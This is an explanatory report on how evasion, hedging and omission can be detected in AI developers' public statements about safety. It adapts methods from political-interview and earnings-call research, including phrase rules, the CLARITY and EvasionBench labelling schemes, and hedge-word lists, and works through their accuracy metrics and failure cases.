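# Detecting evasion and hedging in AI developers' public statements about safety

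## What is being detected, and in which statements

Evasion detection means judging, from a transcript or document, whether a speaker gave the information they were asked for. Researchers in political science and accounting developed it by studying politicians in broadcast interviews and executives on earnings calls, where managers take questions from financial analysts. Some use human coders with a rulebook, others use lists of telltale phrases, and lately many use model judges, which are language models that label texts according to a written rubric. Researchers use related methods to look for vague wording, missing information and signs of lying.

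Companies that build large AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make many public statements about how safe those systems are. An auditor, journalist or regulator could apply the same methods to these statements, but would first have to decide which fault to look for.

### One question, four replies

Suppose a developer planned five tests of whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and two of the five were still running on the day it released the model. A reporter asks the company's head of safety whether the tests had finished before the release. Here are four replies she might give:

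- "No. Three had finished and two were still running."
- "We don't comment on the details of internal testing."
- "I think most of them had finished, though one or two may still have been running."
- "Yes, all five, about a week before."

The first reply is a direct answer. The second is an evasion because it doesn't give the information the reporter asked for. It is also a non-answer, the open kind of evasion, in which a speaker refuses to answer, claims not to know or postpones the question. The third answers the question with hedges, words such as "I think" and "may" that weaken a speaker's commitment to a claim. The reporter still learns roughly what happened, and the hedges are accurate if the speaker hasn't checked the dates. The fourth is deception if the speaker knows the truth, since deception means saying something the speaker knows to be false or misleading. Because this reply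 is direct and unhedged, a method that looks for evasion will not flag it.

Omission means leaving out something that a document should contain under a stated standard, and it can occur without anyone asking a question. Suppose a developer's own policy requires it to report all five tests in the model card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests and risks. If the card describes only three, it omits two, even if every sentence in it is true and firmly worded. Without a standard, a reader can only say that they would have liked more information.

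Evasion can also be concealed, which makes it harder to score. In *Answers and evasions*, the sociologist Clayman (2001) drew on more than 100 British and American news interviews to distinguish overt from covert resistance to a question. His subtlest case is a 1995 interview with John Deutch, then the US deputy secretary of defense, about whether American troops had met chemical weapons in the Gulf War. Deutch first denied "widespread use". Asked about any use at all, he denied "offensive use" by Iraqi troops. Asked about accidental exposure, he denied exposure "in any widespread way". When the interviewer pressed him with "in any way", he replied that an independent study had found no confirmation of widespread use. Each time he sounded responsive but denied something narrower than the interviewer had asked about. A developer does the same if a senator asks whether any test found a risk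 and it replies that no test found a *serious* risk.

Deutch's replies do contain a hedge, "I do not believe", and a method that counts hedges would find it. But "widespread" does the evading, and "widespread" is no hedge; it commits him quite firmly to a smaller claim. The opposite mistake happens too. Ma, Lin and Yang (2026), in *EvasionBench*, trained a model to grade executives' answers, and its commonest error was to mark direct answers as partly evasive, typically because the executive had hedged. One executive, facing the question whether something was still expected to happen, replied "We do expect it to occur soon." The human label was "direct"; the model disagreed. (Their own rubric lists hedging among the signs of a halfway answer, which can't have helped.)

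A true statement can also be evasive. At a bankruptcy hearing in 1966, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but he had also had a personal Swiss account for years. A jury convicted him of perjury, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in *Bronston v. United States* (1973). Chief Justice Burger conceded that the answers may have been "shrewdly calculated to evade", but held that the perjury statute covers only statements the witness does not believe, and that the questioner must notice an unresponsive answer and ask again. If Bronston meant the lawyer to conclude that he had no account of his own, he deceived the lawyer without committing perjury. Anyone can see the evasion from the transcript, but establishing deception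 also requires the bank records and some evidence of what he intended.

"Evasion" sounds like an accusation, and Clayman uses the word only for responses that the people in the interview themselves treat as inadequate. The broader sense includes responses from someone who honestly doesn't know the answer, so a high evasion score is not in itself evidence of bad faith.

### Why people evade

The usual starting point is *Logic and Conversation* (1975), in which the philosopher H. P. Grice argued that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate, and set out that expectation as maxims. A speaker should say as much as the purpose requires and no more (quantity), say only what he believes and has evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation) and be clear (manner). An evasive reply breaks the maxim of relation, and often the maxim of quantity too. Grice also listed ways of failing a maxim,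 which fit the cases above fairly well. A speaker may violate it quietly, as Deutch did, and is then liable to mislead. He may opt out openly ("my lips are sealed"), which is a non-answer. Or two maxims may clash, as when a senator asks a safety researcher for the probability of a catastrophe and the researcher can't be as informative as the senator wants without going beyond the evidence.

Grice admitted that "be relevant" hides questions he found exceedingly difficult, such as what kinds of relevance there are and how they shift during a conversation. Coders face the same difficulty when they decide whether a reply was relevant *enough*. Researchers also disagree about where deception begins. *Deception, trust, and credibility* recounts McCornack's 1992 proposal that breaking any of Grice's four maxims in order to mislead is deceptive, which would make much covert evasion deceptive.

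Grice's maxims describe what a hearer expects but don't explain why a speaker would violate those expectations. The best-known explanation is in *A Situational Explanation of Discourse*, where the University of Victoria psychologists Bavelas, Black and colleagues argue that people turn vague when every direct answer would have bad consequences for them, a situation the psychologists call an avoidance-avoidance conflict. In one experiment, students imagined being a Member of Parliament asked by a hometown reporter which of two highway routes they preferred. Some students learned that both routes had drawbacks and that the constituency was evenly split. The others learned that one route was clearly better and that the voters favoured it. The students in the conflict sent vague telegrams that didn't answer the question, while the rest named a route in theirs. All of them had time to compose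 their replies, so haste can't explain the vagueness, and a letter that a company's lawyers have revised for weeks may be as evasive as a live remark.

The team then studied real politicians at the 1984 leadership convention of the Liberal Party of Canada. An interviewer asked delegates whether the party could win the next election under John Turner, the front-runner. Turner's supporters could say yes, but supporters of his rival, Jean Chrétien, had to slight either the party or their candidate. Chrétien's supporters paused longer before speaking (1.8 seconds on average, against 0.75 for Turner's), and lay judges rated their replies as less direct. This evidence is weaker than the experiment with students. The team analysed only 12 replies from 38 interviews, and the delegates had chosen their own candidates, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The judges also gave their worst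 score for directness to a delegate who began "Ah no. I really don't" and then went on at length, so they may have mistaken length for evasion.

Bull (2003), in *Slippery politicians?*, an article for The Psychologist, reported that four British party leaders gave the requested information in response to 46% of the questions in 33 television interviews. An earlier study by Harris, of different interviews, found a rate of 39%. For comparison, Bull gave rates of 70% for Louise Woodward, an au pair convicted of manslaughter, 78% for Diana, Princess of Wales, and 89% for Monica Lewinsky. Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 6*, repeat these numbers as a contrast between politicians (39–46%) and non-politicians (70–89%), but the non-politician range is based on one interview each with three very famous people.

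Bull's comparison within the 2001 British general election is stronger evidence because it involves the same politicians in both conditions. In six broadcast sessions, the party leaders answered 47% of questions from professional interviewers and 73% of questions from members of the public. By Bull's coding, 58% of the interviewers' questions created the kind of conflict Bavelas describes, compared with 19% of the public's. A reply rate therefore depends on the questions as well as the speaker. A developer whose executives face hostile reporters will score as more evasive than one whose executives go on friendly podcasts, even if both groups would respond identically to the same questions.

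The measured rate also depends on the setting and on how evasion is defined. Bull's *The evasive communicative style of Theresa May* gives the former prime minister a reply rate of 27% in interviews and 11% when she faced the leader of the opposition in Parliament. Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2019), in *Non-answers during conference calls*, found that only about 11% of analysts' questions drew a non-answer from executives. This doesn't show that executives are far more forthcoming than politicians, because Gow and his co-authors searched for explicit phrases such as "I can't give you any specifics", whereas Bull's reply rate counts only responses that supply the information. By 2025 the catalogue in Bull's *The analysis of political equivocation by British political leaders* had reached 43 ways of not replying, and some of them, such as ignoring the question or quietly changing it, involve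 no such phrase.

### Who asks, who drafts, how rehearsed

AI developers discuss safety in at least six kinds of text. The table below splits testimony into two rows because its two halves differ. The entries describe the usual arrangement, but individual companies vary.

| Statement | Who asks | Who drafts the reply | How rehearsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live interview | A journalist or host, who can follow up | The speaker, on the spot | Talking points ready, wording mostly improvised |
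| Testimony, opening statement | The committee sets the subject | The witness, with staff and lawyers | Fully written beforehand |
| Testimony, questions | Legislators | The witness, on the spot | Practised, but live |
| Letter to an official | The official, in writing | Policy staff and lawyers | Fully written, with days or weeks to revise |
| Blog post | Nobody; the company picks the subject | Staff authors and communications staff | Fully written |
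| Model card | Nobody in person; a law or policy may list the contents | Research and safety teams | Fully written, often to a deadline |
| Safety framework (a standing policy on testing for catastrophic risks and on what to do if a test finds one) | Nobody in person; a law or public pledge may list the contents | Safety and policy staff, with senior approval | Fully written, then revised in versions |

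The opening statement and the questioning in a US Senate hearing need separate treatment, because only the questioning resembles an interview. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a witness typically opens by reading a shortened version of written testimony, which most committees must receive at least a day ahead. The questioning also involves some preparation, since committee staff often draft the senators' questions and sometimes meet witnesses beforehand to go over procedure. But preparation has limits. Gow and colleagues observe that companies can script much of an earnings call and choose who takes part, though nobody can tightly control a live exchange.

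A method that scores answers needs questions to score them against, so it suits interviews, questioning in hearings, and letters that respond to an official's list. For a blog post, a model card or a framework, the auditor has to supply the questions. The defensible source for them is a published standard, and the auditor then looks for what the document omits. Burger described the same difference in a footnote. Fraud law can punish a false impression built from literally true statements because the person making them selects and arranges them, whereas lawyers largely decide what comes out under cross-examination. A model card is closer to the first situation, since its author decides everything it includes.

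Methods that infer deception from a speaker's choice of words apply to even fewer statements. They require the speaker to have chosen the words, which isn't the case for a letter that five people edited.

A method built for one kind of speaker may not work on another. Researchers in language technology train and test their systems on material such as presidential interviews and earnings calls. Ma and colleagues suggest that their scheme could work on political interviews and legal depositions, but they leave testing this to future work.

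### Measuring how often a method is right

In a hypothetical example, trained coders read 200 answers and judge 40 to be evasive and 160 responsive. A detection method then classifies the same answers.

| Coders' verdict | Method flags it | Method leaves it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Responsive | 20 | 140 | 160 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The base rate is the share of all answers that are evasive, here 40 of 200, or 20%. Recall is the share of evasive answers that the method flags, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Specificity is the share of responsive answers that it does not flag, here 140 of 160, or 87.5%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are truly evasive, here 30 of 50, or 60%. A company with an answer among the 50 flagged will care most about precision, which falls as evasion becomes rarer even if recall and specificity stay the same.

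Plain accuracy, the share of all 200 that the method gets right, is 85% here. That sounds good until one notices that a method which never flags anything scores 80%. Researchers therefore often report macro-F1. For each category they first compute an F1 score from its precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 for the evasive answers is therefore 0.67. For the responsive answers, treating "responsive" as the target category, precision is 140/150 and recall is 140/160, so F1 is 0.90. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, about 0.78. The method that never flags anything no longer scores well, because its F1 is 0 for evasive answers and 0.89 for responsive ones, giving a macro-F1 of 0.44.

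"Truly evasive" in all this means that human coders said so, which raises the matter of whether they agree with each other. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which two coders agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by luck. In the check that Ma and colleagues ran, two people labelled the same 100 answers as direct, intermediate or fully evasive and agreed on 89. With three equally common labels, luck alone gives agreement on a third, so kappa is (0.89 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333), or 0.835.

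The same raw agreement gives a lower kappa when one label dominates. Suppose two coders each call 20 of 100 answers evasive and 80 responsive, and agree on 90. The agreement expected by chance is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.69. By the conventional bands that Thomas and colleagues use, the first result is "almost perfect" and the second "substantial", though the second pair agreed slightly more often.

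### Which method for which question

| What the reader wants to know | Kind of method that can tell | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the speaker answer the question? | Human coders, phrase rules or a model judge, comparing each reply with its question | The exact question and the full reply |
| Is the claim vague? | A reading of the hedges and of what each one qualifies | The claim, and what the speaker could have known at the time |
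| Is something missing? | A checklist drawn from a stated standard | The document and the standard |
| Did a promise change? | A line-by-line comparison of versions, set against the developer's own account of the revision | Dated copies of both versions |
| Is it false? | A check against outside evidence; word choice offers a hint at most | Test results, records or witnesses that the developer does not control |

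## Scoring whether an answer answers the question

Reporters and senators usually ask several questions at once. Suppose that in another interview, a reporter asks the head of safety from the earlier example whether all five biological-weapons tests had finished before the release, whether anyone outside the company had checked the results, how many staff had objected to the release, and when the company will publish. She replies, "We take biological risk extremely seriously, and this is the most thoroughly tested model we've ever built. Two outside labs checked the results, and we did not release the model until both had signed off. I don't know how many people objected. We're planning to publish in the near future."

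She has answered something, but a single label for the whole reply wouldn't show which question she answered. To score the reply, an auditor splits the question into parts, matches each part with the words that respond to it, labels each pair, and resolves any disagreements between coders. People, phrase rules or a model can do the labelling, and for this reply the result depends on which of them does it.

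### Splitting, pairing, labelling, resolving

Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2024), in *I Never Said That*, collected 3,445 question-and-answer pairs from 287 interviews with the four US presidents from George W. Bush to Joe Biden. Most of the interviewers asked compound questions. Earlier coding schemes had a middle category for replies that address one part of a question and ignore the rest, but so many of these replies would have fallen into it that it would have meant very little. Thomas and colleagues therefore split every compound question and labelled the response to each part separately.

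Before reading the reply, it helps to write down what would count as an answer to each part of the question. Ma and colleagues sort questions by whether they ask for a number, a time, a yes or no, or a reason. The head of safety faces two yes-or-no questions, one request for a number and one for a date. A coder who has noted that the last part needs a date is less likely to accept "the near future" as an answer.

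Pairing questions with responses is difficult. The invented reply follows the order of the questions, but real speakers don't always do so, and one sentence may respond to two parts of a question or none. Thomas and colleagues had ChatGPT propose the splits and pick out the matching passages. Their coders checked these against the original text, rejected bad splits, added parts that ChatGPT had missed and labelled each pair. To test whether the coders were relying on the excerpts alone, the researchers planted 31 pairs in which ChatGPT had altered the text to suggest the wrong label. The coders still chose the right labels.

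Models handle this step less well than people do. In the same study, the human coders agreed about equally often on simple and compound questions, while the models' F1 scores were up to 0.16 higher on the simple ones. Models also did worse when asked to label all the parts of a question at once than when asked to label them one at a time (0.46 against 0.51). An auditor who uses a model should therefore give it one part of the question per request, along with the full reply.

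At least two people should label the answers independently, working from written definitions. Thomas and colleagues gave 317 pairs to all three of their coders, took the majority label, and had an expert in political discourse decide when all three disagreed. They also published each coder's labels, which is worth copying because a split vote marks an answer that a fair reader could label either way. Ma and colleagues had only one person label their 1,000 test answers and a second person check 100 of them.

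### Phrase rules

The easiest way to label thousands of answers is to search them for the wording of a refusal. Gow and colleagues did this for earnings calls in a 2021 study in the Journal of Accounting Research. They drew 1,796 answers at random and had two online workers read each one, mark any non-answer and copy out the shortest phrase that justified the mark. Research assistants settled disagreements. The researchers wrote search rules by hand from 1,296 of these answers, revising them until they classified more than 90% of those answers correctly, and kept the other 500 for testing.

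The rules are regular expressions, search patterns that each match many wordings. The main pattern detects refusals by looking for a negation ("not", "cannot", "without") followed within eight words by a verb of disclosure such as "disclose", "comment" or "elaborate". Everyday verbs such as "give", "provide" and "release" count only if a noun from another list, such as "details", "guidance" or "numbers", appears within the next eight words. Words like "decline", "unable" and "never" can replace the negation. Other patterns match claims of being unable to answer ("I don't know", "we have no idea") and offers to answer later ("offline", "after the call", "another time").

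Refusals were the most common kind of non-answer in the full sample of about two million answers from 2002 to 2015, at 8.2% of answers on an average call. Claims of inability made up 3.6% and offers to talk later 0.2%. Such offers are rare partly because a US regulation restricts companies from sharing information with only some investors. No such rule covers a safety interview, so promises to follow up may be more common there.

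On the 500 test answers, the rules had a recall of 78.87%, a precision of 58.95% and an accuracy of 89.20%. These percentages imply that 71 of the answers were true non-answers, of which the rules caught 56 and missed 15. The rules also wrongly flagged 39 others, so about two in five flags were wrong, which is the relevant figure for a company whose executives have been flagged. The accuracy figure includes 390 ordinary answers that the rules correctly left unflagged, and a method that never flagged anything would have had an accuracy of 85.8%.

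The finding that about 11% of questions draw a non-answer counts every answer the rules flagged, including those flagged by mistake. The true rate depends on which test results carry over to the full sample. If precision and recall stayed the same, about 8% of answers were non-answers. If recall and specificity stayed the same, the figure is closer to 3%, and most of the flags were false alarms. The rules flagged 19% of the test answers, so the test set evidently wasn't typical of the full sample. The flag rate is still usable for comparing similar calls, but it shouldn't be reported as the share of questions that a company refused to answer.

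Small differences in wording can determine whether the rules flag a sentence. They flag "We are not at liberty to disclose that right now" but miss the same sentence with "share" in place of "disclose", because "share" counts only when "with" comes after it. They also miss "I don't think at this point there's anything more I can say about that", because nine words separate the negation from the verb and the pattern allows at most eight.

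The patterns can also miss polite refusals. *What Executives Are Really Saying When They Dodge Questions*, a Stanford Graduate School of Business article about the research, quotes an executive who thought "it will be inappropriate for us to disclose what those plans are". That is plainly a refusal, but the patterns printed in the 2019 version of the study don't match it, because it contains no negation and "inappropriate" isn't among the words they accept in place of one.

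The rules can't detect a polite change of subject, such as when the head of safety responds to the question about the five tests by praising the company's thoroughness. Gow and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Adobe's chief executive, Shantanu Narayen, was asked about the higher prices of the company's software in Australia and kept talking about the importance of another product. They also mention a 2018 call on which Tesla's Elon Musk cut analysts off before they had finished asking their questions.

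The rules do flag her next sentence, which is the most informative one in the reply. "We did not release the model" contains a negation, then "release", then "model", which is on the noun list, presumably because analysts build financial models, so the rules classify the sentence as a refusal. "Risk" and "results" are on the same list. The word "offline" alone counts as an offer to talk later, so the rules would also flag an engineer who mentioned offline testing. Anyone who wants to use the rules on AI developers has to rewrite the word lists first, then test the new lists on answers that weren't used to write them.

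In *Let Me Get Back to You*, Barth, Mansouri and Woebbeking (2023) used a statistical model and a large set of labelled questions and answers to select 1,364 three-word phrases that signal a non-answer. The technique, multinomial inverse regression, estimates how much more or less often each phrase occurs in non-answers than in other answers, and it is practical even with many thousands of candidate phrases. Barth and colleagues say that their list is free of financial context and should therefore work in other settings where people answer questions. The journal version comes with data files, so an auditor could try the approach on safety interviews. The list is probably a better starting point than one full of financial terms such as "earnings" and "assets". But a phrase list of any length would have the same trouble with Narayen, who never said anything that sounded like a refusal.

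### CLARITY: three levels and nine types

A method has to compare the reply with the question to catch a change of subject. That was the task in CLARITY, a 2026 competition at SemEval, a yearly series of shared tests in language technology. The organisers, Thomas and colleagues, supplied the presidential interviews for training and tested entrants on 237 new question-and-reply pairs from 43 interviews. The organisers' scheme has three levels of clarity, divided into nine types. The examples below are invented replies to the question of whether all five tests had finished.

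| Level | Type | What the reply does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | States the information | "No, only three had." |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | Gives it by implication | "The last two reports reached me after the launch." |
| Ambivalent | General | Stays too general to settle the question | "Testing was well advanced." |
| Ambivalent | Partial | Gives only a piece of it | "The first one had." |
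| Ambivalent | Deflection | Takes up the subject but makes another point | "Our tests are the strictest in the industry." |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | Ignores the question | "Customers love this model." |
| Clear non-reply | Declining | Refuses | "I won't go into our schedule." |
| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | Says the speaker doesn't know | "I don't know." |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | Asks what the question means | "Which tests do you mean?" |

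The levels measure how many ways a listener could interpret the reply, not how much the speaker disclosed. The ambivalent level therefore includes both implicit replies, which convey the requested information, and dodging, which conveys none of it. Thomas and colleagues chose this approach, reasoning that coders disagree less about whether a reply is open to several readings than about whether it is a valid answer.

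The coders still disagreed often. Overall kappa in the 2024 paper was 0.644 for the levels and 0.48 for the types. Coders almost never confused a clear reply with a clear non-reply (kappa 0.97), but kappa fell to 0.65 between clear and ambivalent replies and to 0.71 between ambivalent replies and non-replies. Among the types, general and implicit replies were especially hard to tell apart (kappa 0.43). The ambivalent level is also the largest. *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Sage and Greco, 2026) reports that 59% of the answers in the dataset are ambivalent, 31% are clear replies and 10% are clear non-replies.

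A team called TeleAI won both halves of the competition, with a macro-F1 of 0.89 for the levels and 0.68 for the types. (One passage in the organisers' overview gives the top score for levels as 0.85, but the leaderboard shows that figure for second and third place.)

The score for types is lenient. Under the rules on the website of the competition, SemEval's *CLARITY*, a label is correct if it matches any one of the coders' labels. If three coders have called a reply general, implicit and deflection, a system can choose any of the three. To measure how much harder the task is without that allowance, Sage and Greco prompted OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with no worked examples and compared its labels with each coder's in turn on the 308 public test answers. Macro-F1 averaged 0.36. The same system officially scored 0.50 on the competition's hidden answers. Some of that rise must have come from easier material,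 since its score for levels also rose, from 0.63 to 0.74. It is unclear whether the lenient rule also helped the level scores, because the overview applies the rule to the competition as a whole, while Sage and Greco describe a single accepted level for each public test answer.

The overview also understates the winner's result. It reports that TeleAI's 0.68 only equalled the score of the best earlier model, a version of Meta's Llama that the organisers had trained on the interviews. But in the 2024 paper, Llama's 0.68 is for sorting answers into three levels, which it did by predicting a type and converting that into a level. TeleAI's 0.68 seems to be for sorting them into the nine types, so TeleAI probably improved on Llama by a wide margin.

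TeleAI used its model only to classify the type of each reply, then looked up the matching clarity level in the scheme. The model first labeled each reply as a request for clarification, a claim of ignorance, a refusal or something else, and gave a confidence rating. If it chose one of the first three with medium or low confidence, the model reclassified the reply using a prompt written for the types it was likely to confuse. Replies labeled as something else went to a prompt that covered the remaining six types.

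Labelling the type first works partly because a wrong type often still gives the right level. If a model mistakes a deflection for dodging, the level is still correct, since both are ambivalent. Tzouvaras, Skianis and Voulodimos (2026), in *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, used the same method to come third, and found that 58.5% of their system's errors in type left the level correct. The method doesn't always improve the score. Sage and Greco trained a smaller model both ways and got 0.66 each time. In the 2024 paper, labelling the type first raised ChatGPT's score from 0.41 to 0.48 but left the trained Llama's at 0.68. It seems to help most when a model works from instructions alone, perhaps because nine concrete descriptions are easier to apply than the word "ambivalent".

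How people use a model matters about as much as which model they use. Sage and Greco scored 0.74 using GPT-5.2 with a plain prompt, which put them in the middle of the table. A team called AsymVerify scored 0.85 with GPT-5.2 by having it recheck the labels it had been unsure about. It looked for signs of ambiguity in answers it had labeled clear and signs of directness in answers it had labeled ambivalent.

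Tzouvaras and colleagues ran two models, xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini, on every answer. On the hidden test, the models disagreed about 32 of the 237 answers. The combined system's first verdict was right on only 15 of those 32, compared with about 86% of the rest. In a separate trial on the public answers, they had the models read each other's reasoning and reconsider. This changed 16 verdicts, eight for the better and eight for the worse. These results suggest that a person should read the answers on which two models disagree, since having the models reconsider didn't improve accuracy overall.

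For a company under scrutiny, the important errors are clear replies that a system labels as less than clear. On the 308 public answers, the final version of this system labelled 25 of 79 clear replies as ambivalent. It never confused clear replies with non-replies. An auditor who used it to flag everything short of a clear reply would get a recall of about 91% but a specificity of only 68%. The system got 11% of answers wrong when the human coders had been unanimous and 33% when they had split two to one.

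### EvasionBench: how much of the question was answered

EvasionBench, which Ma and colleagues published in January 2026, returns to earnings calls, and its three levels do measure how fully the speaker answered. A direct answer fully addresses the core of the question. An intermediate answer offers related context but sidesteps the analyst's question. A fully evasive answer refuses, ignores the question or goes off topic. The researchers first tried five levels, but agreement between coders stayed below a kappa of 0.5.

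Models did most of the labelling. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each labelled the answers, and when their labels differed, the two models and GPT-5.2 voted on which was better. The vote was needed because the judges tended towards different labels. On the disputed answers, Claude most often chose "direct" (53%), GPT-5.2 most often chose "intermediate" (57%), and Gemini was the most likely of the three to call an answer fully evasive. Ma and colleagues used 84,000 of the resulting labels to train Eva-4B, a model small enough to run on modest hardware.

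The kappa of 0.835 for EvasionBench measures agreement between two people and is not direct evidence about the labels that the models produced. It is also imprecise because it is based on only 100 answers, and values from about 0.74 to 0.93 are compatible with the result. Ten of the eleven disagreements involved the intermediate level.

Eva-4B scored a macro-F1 of 84.9% on the test, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash at 84.6% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 84.4%. In plain accuracy, it beat Gemini by two answers in 1,000 and Claude by seven. These leads mean very little, because chance alone can move a score on a test this size by about two percentage points in either direction. The similar scores aren't surprising, since Eva-4B learned from labels that came largely from Claude and Gemini. The test does show that a small model can label earnings calls about as well as the large ones after training, which raised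 Eva-4B's macro-F1 from 34.3%. An auditor could run such a model without sending transcripts to any AI developer.

About 95% of Eva-4B's 152 errors were between neighbouring levels, and it confused a direct answer with a fully evasive one only about seven times in 1,000. Slightly more than half of the errors were direct answers that it marked as intermediate, often because the speaker had hedged. When an analyst asked for a quantity and the executive listed specific actions without giving a number, Eva-4B tended to make the opposite error, marking the answer as direct when the human coder had marked it as intermediate. The same mistake could easily occur with safety interviews, where a developer who is asked how many dangerous requests got past a model's safeguards can describe the safeguards in great detail instead.

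Ma and colleagues balanced their test so that each level made up a third of it, but real transcripts aren't balanced that way. The difference matters because Eva-4B marked down roughly 79 of the test's 333 direct answers, or 24%. That is not far from the third that Tzouvaras and colleagues' system got wrong on presidential interviews. If 80 of a developer's 100 answers are direct, then at a 24% error rate Eva-4B would mark about 19 of them as intermediate, nearly as many as the 20 that really are less than direct. An intermediate label is therefore best treated as a reason to read the answer, while a fully evasive label deserves more trust.

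Another problem is that Ma and colleagues kept only question-answer pairs totaling at least 500 characters, or roughly 80 words. This filter would exclude a short question answered with "We don't comment on that," although such exchanges are common in live interviews.

Nearly all of these scores come from late-2025 models, which newer ones have since replaced. No EvasionBench scores for the newer models seem to have been published. For CLARITY, Tzouvaras and colleagues reran their system with two later open models, Gemma 4 and Kimi K2.6, and reached 0.84 on the hidden test, compared with 0.85 with Grok and Gemini. Stronger models may improve on these scores, but probably by less than their gains elsewhere would suggest. A third of Eva-4B's errors were on answers that most of the other leading models also got wrong, and answers on which trained coders disagree have no single right label.

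### One reply, three sets of labels

The table applies the phrase rules of Gow and colleagues and the written definitions of both labelling schemes to each part of the head of safety's reply.

| What the reporter asked | What she said | Phrase rules | CLARITY | EvasionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had all five tests finished? | The company takes the risk seriously and has never tested a model more thoroughly | No flag | Ambivalent (deflection) | Fully evasive, or intermediate |
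| Did outsiders check the results? | Two labs did, and signed off before the release | Flag (refuses) | Clear reply (explicit) | Direct |
| How many staff objected? | She doesn't know | Flag (unable) | Clear non-reply (claims ignorance) | Fully evasive |
| When will you publish? | In the near future | No flag | Ambivalent (general) | Intermediate |

The phrase rules flag two of the four parts, one of which was a good answer. They miss the deflection, which the reporter most needed to notice.

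The two labelling schemes also differ on that deflection. Under CLARITY, it falls in the middle level because it has the form of an answer and she never openly withheld anything. EvasionBench lists "silent pivoting" as a sign of full evasion and answering an adjacent topic as a sign of an intermediate answer. Her sentence fits both descriptions, so two careful coders could easily label it differently.

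Her "I don't know" falls in the bottom level of both schemes, although EvasionBench's definition doesn't mention ignorance, so a coder has to infer where it goes. She may have been candid, but anyone who reads CLARITY's three levels as a scale from good to bad will rank an honest admission of ignorance below a smooth deflection. A speaker could then improve her score by deflecting instead of admitting she doesn't know.

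An auditor who wants to measure evasion would do better to label CLARITY's nine types and then regroup them. Explicit and implicit replies count as responsive, and a partial reply counts as responsive only for the part it answers. General replies, deflection and dodging count as covert evasion. Declining, claimed ignorance and requests for clarification form a third group, because the speaker is open about not answering and the reporter can follow up. As with the levels, confusing two types in the same group doesn't change the result. But the regrouping puts a new boundary between implicit and general replies, which coders found hard to separate, so a second person should read every answer near that boundary.

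Without the splitting, most of this detail is lost. The phrase rules class the whole reply as a non-answer, CLARITY classes it as ambivalent and EvasionBench as intermediate. A reader couldn't tell from any of these labels that she had said plainly who checked the results, or that she had avoided saying whether the tests were finished.

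## Telling honest uncertainty from vague wording

EvasionBench's rubric gives a coder a reason to mark down a head of safety who answers a question directly but starts with "I think". That is unfair if she really is unsure. An evaluator who has run one small test should write that a model "probably" lacks an ability, and readers should trust her less if she writes that it "cannot" do it. But a company can also write "probably" to avoid committing itself. Counting hedges won't distinguish these uses, so an auditor needs another method.

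### Why a hedge count misleads

The linguist George Lakoff introduced the term "hedge" in 1972. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes hedges as signs that authors "do not or cannot" back up a statement with facts. An evaluator who has run only one small test cannot, and a company that withholds the facts it has does not, but both write "may". *A Scalable and Adaptive Method for Finding Semantically Equivalent Cue Words* (2017), which cites Ken Hyland's work on hedging in science, describes hedging as a sign of the uncertainty that authors would like to attach to their claims. That may be more or less uncertainty than they actually have.

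Counting hedges can therefore penalize an accurate answer and miss a false one. If the head of safety had accurately said of her five tests, "I think most of them had finished," she would have scored worse than if she had falsely claimed that all five had. Researchers also disagree about whether hedging is a bad sign. EvasionBench counts it against a company, but *Leveraging Language Models to Detect Greenwashing* (2023) lists a *lack* of hedging as a mark of greenwashing (making a company look greener than it is), along with missing commitments, non-specific language and excessive optimism.

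Methods that penalise hedges can misclassify direct answers. In 52% of Eva-4B's errors, the model marked a direct answer down to intermediate, typically because of a hedge. Ma and colleagues attribute one such error, on the answer "We do expect it to occur soon", to the vague timing. But the analyst had asked only whether the company still expected the event, not when. A coder should first check whether a hedge affects the information the question requested. An auditor could also test whether hedges cause these errors by deleting the hedges from a few dozen direct answers, running the model again and counting how many labels change.

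### Word lists

The simplest tools are lists of words that express doubt. Loughran and McDonald built theirs in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (2011) for 10-Ks, the annual reports that US companies file with the securities regulator. They considered how companies most likely used each word that appeared in at least 5% of these reports from 1994 to 2008. Their uncertainty list has 285 words, including "approximate", "depend", "uncertain" and "variability". A second list has 27 weak modal words, such as "could", "might" and "possibly", and a third has 19 strong ones, such as "always", "must" and "will".

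The score for a document is a rate:

$$\text{rate} = 100 \times \frac{\text{listed words in the document}}{\text{all words in the document}}$$

In the average 10-K, 1.20% of the words were on the uncertainty list and 0.43% were on the weak modal list. At about the median length of 20,000 words, those rates give roughly 240 uncertainty words and 86 weak modals. Loughran and McDonald removed tables and exhibits before counting, because exhibits often contain template language. An auditor should likewise remove a model card's tables and standard legal text.

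A model card might say, "The score depends on the prompt, with variability of four points across ten runs." Two of those 14 words are on the uncertainty list, a rate of 14%, which is about twelve times that of the average 10-K. "The model is completely safe" has a rate of zero, even though the first sentence is what a careful evaluator should write.

Loughran and McDonald had found a similar problem in an older dictionary from psychology. Almost three-quarters of the "negative" words it counted in 10-Ks were words like "tax", "cost" and "liability", which aren't negative in business, and "cancer" mostly identified drug companies. Their own lists could fail in the same way on AI developers' statements, where "variability" is an ordinary statistical term.

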